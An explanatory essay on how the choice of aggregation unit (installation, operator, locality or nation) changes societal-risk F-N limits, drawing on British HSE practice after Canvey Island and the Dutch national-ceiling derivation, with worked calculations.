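# Choosing the unit for societal risk limits: installation, operator or nation

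## What a societal risk limit measures and how the unit changes it

Societal risk, also called group risk, is the risk of accidents that kill several people at once. Safety engineers describe it by how often such accidents happen and how many people they kill. Regulators of chemical plants, dams, road tunnels and ships have set limits on it, usually of the form "accidents that kill N or more people may happen at most so many times a year". Any such limit needs a unit of aggregation, such as a plant, a site, a company or a whole country, whose accident frequencies are added up and compared with the limit. The same numerical limit can be a thousand times stricter with one unit than with another.

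*Safety Standards*, a chapter of a TU Delft engineering textbook, gives the Dutch limit for major industrial hazards as 10⁻³/N² a year for each facility, where N is the minimum number of deaths. For N = 10 that is 10⁻⁵ a year, so one plant may have an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years on average. If the country had 1,000 plants, all exactly at the limit, together they would have 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻² such accidents a year, or one a century. The number of plants is realistic, since one way to derive the Dutch limit is to divide a national ceiling among about 1,000 plants. Someone who lived there for 70 years would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such accident, even though every plant complied with the limit.

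### From a list of accidents to a curve and a limit

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. To draw one, an analyst lists the accident scenarios with their frequencies and death tolls, and for each value of N adds up the frequencies of the scenarios that kill at least N people. *Risk Curve*, a chapter of TU Delft teaching material, gives the example of a system with two scenarios: an accident that kills 10 people, with a probability of 10⁻² a year, and one that kills 100, with a probability of 10⁻³ a year.

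| Number of deaths, N | Scenarios that kill at least N | F(N), per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | both | 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 |
| 11 to 100 | only the 100-death accident | 0.001 |
| more than 100 | none | 0 |

The result is a staircase that descends from left to right. The first step is at 0.011 because an accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills ten or more. The area under the staircase equals the expected (average) number of deaths per year, which is 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2.

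A limit line is drawn on the same graph, and the curve should stay below it at every N. Most limit lines have the form F = C/N^a. The constant C sets the line's height and equals the frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths. The exponent a sets the steepness. With a = 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths may happen a tenth as often, and with a = 2, only a hundredth as often. Engineers call a line with a = 1 risk neutral and one with a = 2 risk averse.

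The slope of a limit line matters a great deal at high death tolls. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review of limits for the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists a maximum of 10⁻³/N for hazardous plants in Hong Kong and 10⁻³/N² in the Netherlands. The two limits are equal at one death, but Hong Kong's is ten times as lenient at ten deaths and a thousand times as lenient at 1,000.

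Researchers disagree about whether people really have the preference that a steep line expresses. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj calculates that if preventing one ordinary death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, then a = 2 implies a value of 700 million francs for each death in an accident that kills 100. Spouge and Skjong cite British rail-industry surveys in which the public did not want extra weight on accidents with many deaths, once the researchers had removed confounding factors such as blame and lack of control.

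The two-scenario system also shows how the choice of unit can change the result. Spouge and Skjong list the line F = 0.1/N as the maximum for road tunnels in Italy and the Czech Republic. That line permits 0.01 a year at ten deaths and 0.001 a year at 100. Each scenario alone lies exactly on the line, but the curve that includes both reaches 0.011 a year at ten deaths, 10% above the limit. An engineer who checks scenarios one at a time would therefore pass a system that fails as a whole. Many companies check scenarios this way with a risk matrix, a grid with a box for each combination of likelihood and severity. TU Delft notes that such a matrix generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events.

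### Adding and splitting

What holds for scenarios inside one plant holds for separate plants too. If source i has the curve F_i(N), the curve for all of them together is

F_total(N) = F_1(N) + F_2(N) + … + F_n(N)

for every N. The sum is exact as long as each accident belongs to a single source. If one earthquake or one shared weakness strikes several plants together, their deaths count as one larger accident, and the combined curve stretches to the right as well as rising.

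For n identical units, the sum is n × F(N). On the logarithmic scales that analysts use, the curve moves up by the same distance everywhere. The worst accident kills no more people than before, but it is n times as frequent, and expected deaths are n times as high.

Conversely, dividing a site into smaller units can let a failing site pass. Suppose accidents with ten or more deaths have a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year at a site, three times the limit of 10⁻⁵. If the site consists of four equal units and the operator submits a separate assessment for each, every unit has a frequency of 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ and passes, although the danger to people across the road is unchanged. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the unit in advance, so that the operator cannot choose its boundaries, or by dividing the limit along with the site, which is called allocation. Under allocation, each of the four units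 gets a quarter of the limit, 0.25 × 10⁻⁵, and all four fail.

Splitting can also be physical, and then the incentives are harder to judge. Spouge and Skjong object that one line for ships of all sizes is too strict for a large ship and too lenient for a small one. Owners might replace a large ship with several small ones, which could raise the total risk. Under the Dutch line, a plant whose one possible accident kills 100 people may have that accident 10⁻⁷ times a year, which comes to 10⁻⁵ expected deaths a year. If four plants whose accidents each kill 25 people replace it, each may have its accident 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. Together they may cause 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year, sixteen times as many as the single plant. In general, splitting one source into k smaller ones multiplies the permitted expected deaths by k^a, so a steeper line rewards splitting more. Someone who supports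 the steep line could reply that this is the intended result, since the worst possible accident now kills 25 people instead of 100. The disagreement is then about how much more frequent small accidents may become in exchange for that reduction.

Dividing a limit is also difficult when the units are unlike each other. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) began this criticism, arguing that limit lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a compact version of the proof. If two systems each only just meet their limits, the pair should only just meet the limit for the pair. Because frequencies add, the limit for the pair has to be the sum of the two limits.

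Now suppose each system has the limit 1/N. System 1 has an accident that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year, and System 2 has one that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year, so both lie exactly on the line and are just tolerable. If the limit for the pair is 2/N, it permits accidents that kill at least 10 people 0.2 times a year. The pair has them 0.11 times a year, which is 55% of the permitted level, and it uses no larger share at any other N. If the limit for the pair stays at 1/N, the pair exceeds it by 10% at N = 10. The pair does not lie exactly on either limit because the two systems' curves touch the line at different values of N, so each system is below its limit where the other reaches its own.

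This complicates allocating a national limit but does not rule it out. The error is on the safe side, because if every part stays within its share, the total stays within the national limit. But the total can also stay within the limit when one part exceeds its share, so a regulator may refuse a plant that the national limit would have allowed.

Høj shows a related weakness of a single limit line. Under the limit 0.01/N, a system with one possible accident that lies on the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. A system whose curve touches the line at every N up to about 1,000 has 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many, yet both are just acceptable. Plants held to the same limit line may therefore account for different shares of the expected harm.

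Evans and Verlander would prefer decision makers to minimise the average harm from accidents. Expected deaths do add consistently. The two systems above have one expected death a year each, so the pair has exactly two. But the choice of unit still matters, because a ceiling of 0.01 expected deaths a year for each plant allows ten a year across 1,000 plants.

### Individual risk, which stays put

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person, or a person at a given place. For a single accident, TU Delft calculates it as the probability of the accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it happens. Suppose a plant has an accident probability of 10⁻⁵ a year, and an accident would have a one in ten chance of killing a person in a nearby house. The individual risk at the house is then 10⁻⁶ a year, which is the Dutch limit for new houses and schools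 near such plants. A second plant next door would raise this figure, but any number of plants built far away would leave it unchanged.

This is why choosing the unit is a much bigger problem for societal limits than for individual ones. Individual risk is calculated for the place where a person lives, so it includes every hazard close enough to kill someone there, whereas a societal limit has no such natural boundary.

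TU Delft illustrates the difference with a car that has a 10⁻⁵ chance a year of causing a death through technical failure. An owner might well accept that, since ordinary traffic in the Netherlands kills about four people in 100,000 each year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, they cause 0.01 deaths a year, and probably nobody notices. If it sells 10 million, they cause 100 deaths a year, against a national road toll of about 650. Each owner's risk is the same in both cases, but TU Delft expects public indignation in the second.

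These failures kill people one at a time, but the Dutch limit for industrial plants applies only to accidents that kill ten or more. A limit of that kind would exclude all 100 deaths, however many cars the maker sold, whereas a measure of expected deaths would include them.

### The units on offer

Between a single scenario and a whole country there are several places to stop adding:

- A scenario is one way in which one thing can go wrong. This is the unit of the risk matrix.
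- An installation is one hazardous unit, such as a storage tank and its pipework. A site is everything hazardous that one operator controls at one location.
- An operator is a company with all its sites. Shah and Moosemiller (2012), in *Understanding and developing quantitative risk criteria*, list the reconciling of limits for a unit with limits for a business or group among the pitfalls that companies face.
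- A route is a road, railway or tunnel, where the source of danger moves.
- An industry or activity is every instance of one kind of hazard. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, compares rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001 in this way, each transport mode as a whole.
- A nation, or part of one, is the largest unit in common use. In its teaching slides on landslides, NGI, the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, points out that analysts can draw F-N curves for a country, a province or a state, and that the number of landslides and deaths within the chosen area determines the limits that follow.

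A limit made for one of these units works badly for another. Dutch authorities once applied their line for industrial installations to the risk that Schiphol airport poses to people nearby, and the airport exceeded it by a wide margin. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line was inapplicable and that the result did not show whether the airport was acceptable. That seems right, because an international airport concentrates traffic that could have been spread over many smaller airfields, and its benefits are far larger than those of a filling station. But the result does not show that the airport's risk was acceptable either, and that question stays open until someone sets a limit for airports.

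Many limits are set per unit, such as a kilometre of road, a flight-hour or a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), rather than for a named entity. Holický (2007), in *Optimization Of Risk Criteria For Road Tunnels*, expresses F-N curves per tunnel per year or per kilometre of tunnel per year. The two units can rank the same tunnels differently, because a long tunnel may have a high risk as a whole but an ordinary risk per kilometre.

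A denominator can also remove the reward for splitting, if the limit rises in proportion to it. The Dutch limit for road transport of dangerous goods, in Spouge and Skjong's list, is 10⁻²L/N², where L is the length of the road in kilometres. Four kilometres of road have four times the allowance of one, so dividing the road into sections doesn't change the total. Austria's line for road tunnels, below which the risk counts as negligible, is 0.1√L/N². A four-kilometre tunnel therefore has only twice the allowance of a one-kilometre tunnel, and an operator can double the total allowance by treating it as four separate one-kilometre tunnels.

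When a limit is set per unit of activity, the number of deaths it permits rises with activity. In the same list, the maximum for Britain's railways was 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per train-kilometre. That permits 19 deaths a year at 100 million train-kilometres and 38 at 200 million, although no one decided that 38 was tolerable.

### What a regulator has to ask about a unit

To judge any of these choices, it helps to ask who can act on the total risk, who bears it, and how it changes as the number of units grows.

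Controlling the total risk requires authority over all its sources. A plant manager can make one plant safer but cannot stop a competitor from building another. A company can move money from its safest site to its most dangerous one, but only a government can decide how many plants a country should have. When a limit covers more than any one party controls, someone has to divide it among the parties, or nobody is responsible for an excess. TU Delft makes this point about national limits, which need local limits to put them into effect.

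A town beside four storage tanks bears the combined risk of all four, which a separate limit for each tank ignores. The case for adding up the risk across a whole country is less obvious, because no resident lives near more than a few of its plants. Spouge and Skjong, drawing on a 1991 report by a British advisory committee on dangerous substances, find no fundamental basis for limiting societal risk unless it falls on a single identifiable community, and they doubt that a ship is one. The Dutch committee that advised on flood defences instead judged societal risk first at the national level, because local developments can add up to a risk that society as a whole finds unacceptable. The choice between these views depends largely on whether a disaster every few years, each in a different town, harms the nation beyond the harm to the towns themselves.

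People disagree most about how limits should treat growth. Spouge and Skjong hold that larger activities inevitably carry larger societal risks but are no less acceptable, because they also bring larger benefits. They would prefer limits that rise with the value of the activity, and mention an oil and gas company that scales its limit lines to the value of the asset. On that view, a thousand plants may acceptably cause a thousand times the harm of one. The car example suggests otherwise, because the 100 deaths still seem like something a government should have been asked about, even though each of the 10 million owners gets the same benefit at the same risk as each of the first thousand. The difference matters in practice when a company applies to build plant number 1,001. Under a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each plant, the regulator checks only the new plant. Under a national ceiling of 10⁻² that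 the first thousand plants have already used up, the regulator has to refuse the application or make the existing plants safer.

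## Britain: a limit for one industrial site

Britain judges chemical plants one site at a time, so a proposed site faces the same test however many others already exist. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. HSE considers a risk intolerable when no benefit can justify it. Below the limit, operators must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

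HSE calls the figure a guideline and asks readers to apply it with common sense. It intends the limit for major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit other hazards, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. The limit is also a single point on the F-N graph and not a line. For its inspectors, HSE extended the point into a line with a slope of 1, F = 0.01/N, in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which cover sites with large stocks of dangerous substances.)

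### What counts as one activity

The limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", which a footnote defines as an activity "from which risk is assessed as a whole". On its own, that definition is nearly circular, because it makes the unit whatever the analyst chose to assess. The footnote's three examples define the unit more clearly: all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one location or within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

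For a chemical plant, the unit depends on both ownership and place. A company with ten sites gets ten separate allowances, and ten companies on one industrial estate also get ten between them. A company can't split a site by treating each tank as a separate activity, but it can sell part of the site. Suppose accidents with 50 or more deaths have a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year at one plant, above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the owner sells half the plant to another firm and the risk divides evenly, each firm has 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and meets the limit, although the tanks are the same and haven't moved.

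A regulator might be able to use the wording to resist this. "Within a site boundary" could mean everything behind one fence, whoever owns it, and HSE illustrates the limit with a "major chemical site or complex" next to a housing estate. But the more natural reading is that one company must control all the units, and that "or" only separates two ways of describing where they are.

Ownership matters less in the other two examples. Several freight companies may use the same railway line, but the footnote counts the line as one activity. A 300-kilometre pipeline also has the same allowance as a 10-kilometre one, whereas the Dutch limit for road transport rises with every kilometre. The fixed allowance is strict for a long pipeline, because each town along it is near only a few kilometres of pipe and bears a small part of the total risk. An operator could also easily avoid the limit by declaring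 one pipeline to be two.

### The companies around Canvey Island

HSE took the figure from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary east of London. It says the limit reflects the risk that society was prepared to tolerate from a major accident at the installations there. Parliament discussed reports on the risk, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements.

The handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* traces the investigation to a dispute over new refineries. Occidental and United Refineries each had planning permission to build one in the area, and a public inquiry considered whether the government should revoke United's. HSE published its first report in 1978. A second, in 1981, used revised methods and found rather lower risks. According to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament's proceedings, the investigators were asked to look beyond any one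 company and determine the overall risks from "possible major interactions between existing or proposed installations in the area".

The same parliamentary answer lists five companies in the study area whose stocks were large enough to require a hazard survey under regulations then in draft: British Gas, Mobil, Calor Gas, Shell and Fisons. Another Hansard answer, from two days earlier, adds Texaco and London and Coastal Oil Wharves, whose storage sites the investigators thought needed protective walls. That makes at least seven companies with existing sites, besides the two with planned refineries. The list may have changed a little before the 1981 report, but it must still have included more than one company.

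The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, said in a debate recorded in Hansard that the study area was nine miles long and two and a half miles across at its widest. He cited the finding that British Gas, the most dangerous operator, accounted for only about a third of the total risk from existing installations.

One of Braine's complaints was that the report averaged the risk over this whole area. The report put people there at three times the risk of people elsewhere in the country, but he guessed that families next to the gas terminal faced ten times the risk. He was right that an average over nine miles is a poor guide to the risk on any one street. The wide area was still right for societal risk, which needs every source that could cause a large accident, but the report should have used a different map for individual risk, which depends on where a person lives.

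He also blamed "piecemeal planning decisions" for the concentration of plants. The investigators had concluded that the two refineries, with some improvements, would not add significantly to the existing risk. Braine called this a lunatic conclusion, since the same report found the existing risk too high. Both findings can be true, but if each new plant adds only a little to a large total, a regulator who considers only the added risk can approve every one in turn.

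### One community and the whole country

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised HSE's parent commission, turned the Canvey figure into a general criterion. In 1991 it reported on the transport of chlorine, ammonia, liquefied gas, petrol and explosives by road and rail, and on the handling of dangerous cargoes in ports. Williamson (1992), then Britain's chief inspector of explosives, summarises the report in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*.

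The committee drew two parallel lines on the F-N graph, both with a slope of 1. The upper line passes through what Williamson calls the Canvey point, 500 or more deaths at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so its equation is F = 0.1/N. The lower line, a thousand times lower, marks negligible risk. Risks above the upper line are intolerable "if concentrated in any one locality", whoever causes them.

The committee drew a separate line for the whole country, the national scrutiny level. It calculated this line by multiplying the tolerable risk per tonne of dangerous cargo handled at Canvey by the tonnage handled nationally. A national risk close to the line calls for special study but is not necessarily intolerable. Although the committee set a limit for a community, it could not decide whether any level of national risk should count as intolerable.

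Suppose, using invented tonnages, that Canvey handles 5 million tonnes a year and the whole country 100 million. The national scrutiny level is then 20 times the Canvey line. At 500 deaths, the Canvey line is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so the national level is 4 × 10⁻³, or once in 250 years. The committee also allowed a local scrutiny level for each port, scaled in the same way. A port that handles 1 million tonnes has a level of 4 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the local limit. A port that handles 10 million would have a level of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the local limit, so the limit applies instead. The national scrutiny level therefore grows with trade, but no community has to accept more risk than the people of Canvey did.

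Williamson concedes that the committee did not fully resolve how to compare national estimates with the local limit. If the risk from all the country's traffic is below the limit for one locality, the risk in every locality must be below it too, but a national risk above the limit does not show whether any particular town exceeds it. In the explosives study, analysts estimated the national risk by dividing routes with typical features into sections and calculating as if all the country's explosives traffic passed through each section in turn. For the road, 28 sections and 11 sizes of load gave 308 pairs of frequency and death toll. The committee judged the resulting national risks from road and rail not intolerable, but high enough to need reducing.

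### From a cluster to one company

The unit became smaller between 1991 and 2001. The committee's limit, like the Canvey study, covered all the hazards to a locality, whereas the 2001 limit covers only one company's plant within it. HSE cites the Canvey study and the committee's endorsement in support of the 2001 figure but does not mention that the unit had changed.

If nothing else had changed, the effect would have been large. Seven companies, each allowed the whole of the committee's line, could together have had seven times the risk that ministers judged just tolerable. But HSE also lowered the number of deaths from 500 to 50 and left the frequency at one in 5,000. The committee's line permits accidents with 50 or more deaths 2 × 10⁻³ times a year, so the new limit is ten times as strict at that point. The combined effect depends on how many companies share a place:

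| Companies at one location, each exactly at the 2001 limit | Combined frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths, per year | Share of the committee's limit for one locality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 70% |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 200% |

HSE turned a limit derived from a cluster into a limit for one firm, but it also made the limit ten times stricter, which more than offset the change in a cluster the size of Canvey's. The combined risk would exceed the committee's line only in a place with more than ten companies, all at their limits. The same would hold at any other death toll if the 2001 point also lies on a line with a slope of 1, as HSE's guidance to inspectors assumes. HSE gave no reason for the cut where it set the limit, so it is unclear whether HSE meant the cut to compensate for the smaller unit.

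Still, unlike the company limit, the locality limit gave the regulator a reason to refuse another plant in a crowded place even if that plant was safe by itself. Castle Point Borough Council's *major industrial accidents* lists two current sites on Canvey Island in the upper tier of the COMAH rules, the class with the largest stocks of dangerous substances. Each has its own allowance of one in 5,000, and a third site would get its own as well.

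### The national sum

HSE had about 1,400 sites under the COMAH rules in 2009. If all of them were exactly at the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year for accidents with 50 or more deaths, there would be 1,400 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.28 such accidents a year, or one every 3.6 years. In its guidance to inspectors, HSE converts the 2001 limit into 75,000 on a scale that appears to be in chances per million a year. That comes to 0.075 expected deaths a year for each site, the same figure that Høj calculated for a system that touches the line 0.01/N at every N up to about 1,000. For 1,400 sites, the total would be 105 expected deaths a year.

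Britain has nothing like that. The Flixborough explosion of 1974, the country's best-known chemical disaster, killed 28 people. The explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in December 2005 injured more than 40 people, according to the UK Government's *The Buncefield Investigation*, and killed nobody. Britain had no industrial accident of 50 deaths from 2001 to 2026. At a rate of 0.28 such accidents a year, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand.

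The main reason is that few sites are near the limit. In O'Donnell (2009), *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, an HSE specialist reports that about 50 of the 1,400 sites exceeded it, or under 4%. A site can hold enough fuel or chlorine to fall under the rules but add nothing to the national frequency, because too few people live or work within reach for an accident to kill 50. If the 50 sites averaged twice the limit and the other 1,350 averaged a hundredth of it, the national frequency would be about 0.023 a year, or one accident in 44 years.

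Those averages are guesses, and the count alone can't replace them. Fifty sites at ten times the limit would produce an accident every ten years even if the other sites never had one. But HSE's estimates are probably too high. Operators hold legal consent to store a maximum quantity of each substance, and HSE has to calculate as if the full quantity were present, even where the operator keeps much less. *QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004), which developed a better screening tool, found that HSE's existing quick tool overstates the frequency of the worst accidents, and does so more for larger accidents. It is not clear how much HSE relied on the older tool for its count. HSE's seminar flyer *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009) dates the original estimates to 2001–2004 and puts the number of sites needing new policies at about 55.

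O'Donnell describes the threshold as an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people, but the 2001 limit applies to deaths. If HSE's estimates included people who would survive a dangerous dose, some of the 50 sites would comply with the limit as written.

Britain has no limit on the total national risk from hazardous sites. By 1992 HSE had recognised that each new housing development near such a site adds very little to that total, but that thousands of them would add a lot if nobody controlled them. It responded by controlling each development, and never said how large the total could become.

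### Establishments and their neighbours

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* defines the legal unit for chemical sites. An establishment is the whole location under one operator's control where at least a listed quantity of a dangerous substance is present in one or more installations. An installation is a technical unit within the establishment, together with the pipework, private railway sidings, docks and jetties that it needs. The operator is whoever controls how the establishment runs.

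This nearly matches the 2001 footnote, with one operator and one location. It adds up an operator's stock across the whole location, so the operator can't escape the rules by dividing the stock among several tanks. But it doesn't add up the stock of separate operators. If two firms on either side of a fence each hold 90% of the listed quantity, both are outside the regulations, although a single firm with the same tanks would hold 180% and be covered.

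The regulations define a neighbouring establishment as one so close to another that it increases the risk or consequences of a major accident. Establishments that could trigger accidents at one another form a domino group. The rules come from a 2012 European directive, which requires the authorities to identify these groups and the operators in them to exchange information, so that each can allow for the combined hazard in its safety plans. HSE's guidance to inspectors describes a way for operators to do this in their safety reports, by listing nearby installations that might start an accident on their site or be affected by one there.

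Suppose sites A and B are next to each other, and an explosion at either could kill at most 30 people. If each operator's assessment covers only its own site, neither site has an accident that reaches 50 deaths, and the 2001 limit doesn't affect either. But if a fire at A can spread to B, a single accident could kill up to 60. An operator who includes the knock-on effect will find this accident, and domino groups exist to give operators the information they need to include it.

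But a domino group has no limit of its own, and it includes sites only if an accident can spread from one to another. An accident at either of two plants on opposite sides of a town, five kilometres apart, could kill people in the town centre. Residents face the combined frequency of accidents at both plants, but neither plant can set off the other, so they do not form a domino group. The Canvey study had the same emphasis, since its terms of reference concerned interactions between installations. The advisory committee's limit for a locality counted every source of risk, connected or not.

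### The 2007 consultation and what followed

After finding about 50 sites above the limit, HSE published a consultation document, CD212, in April 2007 on behalf of several government departments. It proposed using societal risk to decide which safety measures a site needs and what can be built around it, decisions that had mostly relied on individual risk. HSE's *Views sought on societal risk* (2007), which announced the consultation, described societal risk as the number of people, on the site or around it, that "a single incident occurring at a site" could harm. The unit was still the site, and nuclear installations were excluded because they have their own rules.

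The government received 94 replies, which HSE summarised in *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*. Of the 76 respondents who answered the main question, 97% agreed that societal risk should be considered in controlling major hazard sites. Several respondents commented on the unit. Some asked whether the policy should cover pipelines, which the 2001 footnote already counted as separate activities. Others asked whether the calculation should include a site's own workers, and whether it should use permitted or actual stocks. A few doubted that HSE's method was precise enough for decisions about a particular site. That objection is stronger for a limit at one site than for a national total, where some of the errors would cancel out.

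The frequency of accidents at a site depends mostly on the operator, but the number of deaths depends on how many people live nearby, which planners and developers decide. A site can therefore exceed the limit because homes have been built close to it, even if its tanks and safety record have not changed. Companies thought it unfair that they should pay when this happens. Most of those who commented said that whoever raises the risk should pay for the remedy, the operator for changes on the site and the developer for new housing. This is a reasonable split, but it leaves open who is responsible for a site that was already above the limit when the policy began.

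Respondents also worried about gradual development around sites. According to O'Donnell, HSE's planning advice counted the people who would live in a proposed development but not those who already lived around the site. The unit for planning advice was therefore a single proposal, and many small housing schemes could each pass. Of the 74 respondents who answered a question on this, 89% wanted HSE to give societal-risk advice on individual proposals, partly as a check on gradual growth.

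HSE ran trials in three volunteer planning areas containing seven major hazard sites, and calculated the risk both for the existing population and for the population that local plans would bring. Some of the candidate risk measures gave extra weight to large death tolls, and O'Donnell notes that these could lead to inconsistent decisions if developers split their schemes into smaller ones ("salami slicing"). Suppose a measure squares the number of deaths, and a developer wants to house 400 people in a place where one accident would kill them all. As one scheme, it scores 400² = 160,000 times the accident frequency. As four schemes of 100 people each, it scores 4 × 100² = 40,000 times the same frequency, a quarter as much for the same houses. Expected deaths give the same total either way. HSE's project leaned towards leaving out the extra weight, mainly because its reviews found little evidence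 that the public wants it.

One idea from the trials would have applied the limit to an area of land instead of a site. O'Donnell shows a map that divides the land around a site into one-hectare squares and gives the expected deaths a year in each. A value above 0.01 suggests that further building is inadvisable. If analysts included every nearby hazard, the map would show the combined risk to a town between several plants, whoever owned them, which the company limit does not do. But under a limit per hectare, ten adjoining hectares with 0.009 expected deaths a year each would all pass, despite a total of 0.09. O'Donnell lists the difficulty of choosing sound limits as a drawback of mapping risk this way.

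HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010/11 if other departments agreed, but it does not appear to have done so. The later version of its guidance to inspectors, which already drew on the research into weighting, states that the 2001 criterion is the only one Britain has adopted for societal risk. It adds that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions where the risk was purely societal, and that operators should make low-cost improvements voluntarily and wait for old plant to wear out before making larger ones. The inspectors' diagram of societal risk labels the top region "highly uncomfortable", while the diagram for individual risk labels it "intolerable". HSE now advises planners on developments near major hazard sites and pipelines using a published method, and gives most of its answers through a web application, one proposal at a time.

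## The Netherlands: from a national ceiling to a limit for each installation

HSE set a limit for one site and never fixed a national total. Dutch engineers first asked how much harm an activity may cause in the whole country, and then how much of it each installation may contribute. The idea came from work for the Technical Advisory Committee for Water Defences (TAW), which advised the Dutch government on dikes. For that committee, Vrijling looked for an acceptable probability of failure in two ways, by economic calculation and from accident statistics, in *Some considerations of an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands* (1985). *A framework for risk evaluation* (Houben, Vrijling and van Hengel, 1995) and *Acceptable risk as a basis for design* (Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben, 1998) developed the approach further.

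TAW argues for the national level because local decisions can add up to a total risk that society would reject. A council weighs a plant's jobs against its danger, and each approval may be right, but nobody in the process looks at the total. The evidence about what society accepts, such as yearly deaths from traffic or flooding, is also mostly national. On this view, a local limit is only a way of keeping the national total down.

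The approach treats accident statistics as a record of what society has accepted after weighing costs and benefits, which economists call revealed preference. This is a strong assumption, since a death toll can also persist because the people who bear it have little influence, or because nobody has found a cheap way to reduce it.

### The ceiling and the number 100

TU Delft gives TAW's limit for one activity in the whole country as

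E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ β·100

where N is the number of people the activity kills in a year.

- E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year.
- σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly number, a measure of how much it varies from year to year.
- k is the weight on that variation. TAW proposed k = 3. With k = 0, the formula would be a plain limit on expected deaths.
- β is a policy factor that depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much people gain from it. TU Delft lists 100 for mountaineering, 10 for riding a motorcycle, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for factories and filling stations.

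The σ term makes rare, large accidents count for more than frequent small ones. TU Delft compares two systems that each have 0.01 expected deaths a year. One kills one person with a probability of 0.01 a year, and the other kills 100 people with a probability of 0.0001. If an accident has probability p and always kills N people, the variance of the toll (the square of σ) is pN² − (pN)² = p(1 − p)N². That makes σ about 0.1 for the first system and 1.0 for the second. With k = 3, expected deaths plus kσ, the total that counts against the ceiling, is 0.31 for the first system and 3.01 for the second, about ten times as much.

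TU Delft misprints this variance as p(1 − p)N, without the square on N. Its table therefore shows almost the same σ for both systems, 0.0995 and 0.1000, which contradicts the point of the example. The newer edition has the same formula but gives σ as 0.0099 and 0.995, and the first value is ten times too small. The local limit depends on this square.

TU Delft attributes the 100 to accident statistics but does not derive it. If a million people each faced exactly TU Delft's individual limit of β × 10⁻⁴ a year, there would be 100β deaths a year, which would reach the national ceiling before σ adds anything. If all 17 million Dutch people faced that risk, there would be 1,700β deaths a year. The ceiling for one activity is about a seventeenth of that, which would make sense if some 17 activities had to share the total.

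Driving has β = 1, so its ceiling is 100 deaths a year, but about 650 people die on Dutch roads each year. If the statistics showed what society accepts, the formula should not reject the activity that defines β = 1. The 100 looks more like a rounded judgement about a suitable order of magnitude than a measurement.

### Dividing the ceiling among installations

Vrijling and colleagues then converted the national ceiling into a limit line for each installation. The derivation goes as follows.

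1. Each installation has one possible accident, which kills N people with a small probability p a year. Because p is small, the variance is very nearly pN².
2. The installation lies exactly on the limit line, so p = C/N². Its variance is then C, whatever the value of N.
3. There are N_A installations and their accidents are independent, so their variances add up to N_A·C. The national standard deviation is √(N_A·C).
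4. If the expected deaths are small enough to ignore, the ceiling becomes k√(N_A·C) ≤ β·100. Solving for C gives the highest line that respects it:

C = (β·100 / (k√N_A))²

The second step explains the steep slope of the Dutch line. With an exponent of 2, a plant that could kill ten people and a plant that could kill 1,000 add the same amount to the national variance when both are on the line. With any other exponent, the size of the accident would stay in the formula, so a regulator couldn't calculate one C for every plant.

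The formula is easier to read as (100β/k)² divided by N_A, where (100β/k)² is the constant of a limit line for the whole country, shared equally among N_A installations. With β = 0.03 and k = 3, the national line is 1/N². Dividing it among 1,000 installations gives C = 10⁻³, the constant of the Dutch line for industrial installations. With 2,000 installations the line would be half as high, at 5 × 10⁻⁴/N², and with 500 it would be twice as high.

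The fourth step left out the expected deaths. With 1,000 installations on the line 10⁻³/N², k·σ is exactly 3, which equals the ceiling of 0.03 × 100. Adding the expected deaths, 1/N a year for all the installations together, puts the total above the ceiling.

| Deaths in each accident | Expected deaths per year | k·σ | Total | Share of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 133% |
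| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 103% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.01 | 100% |

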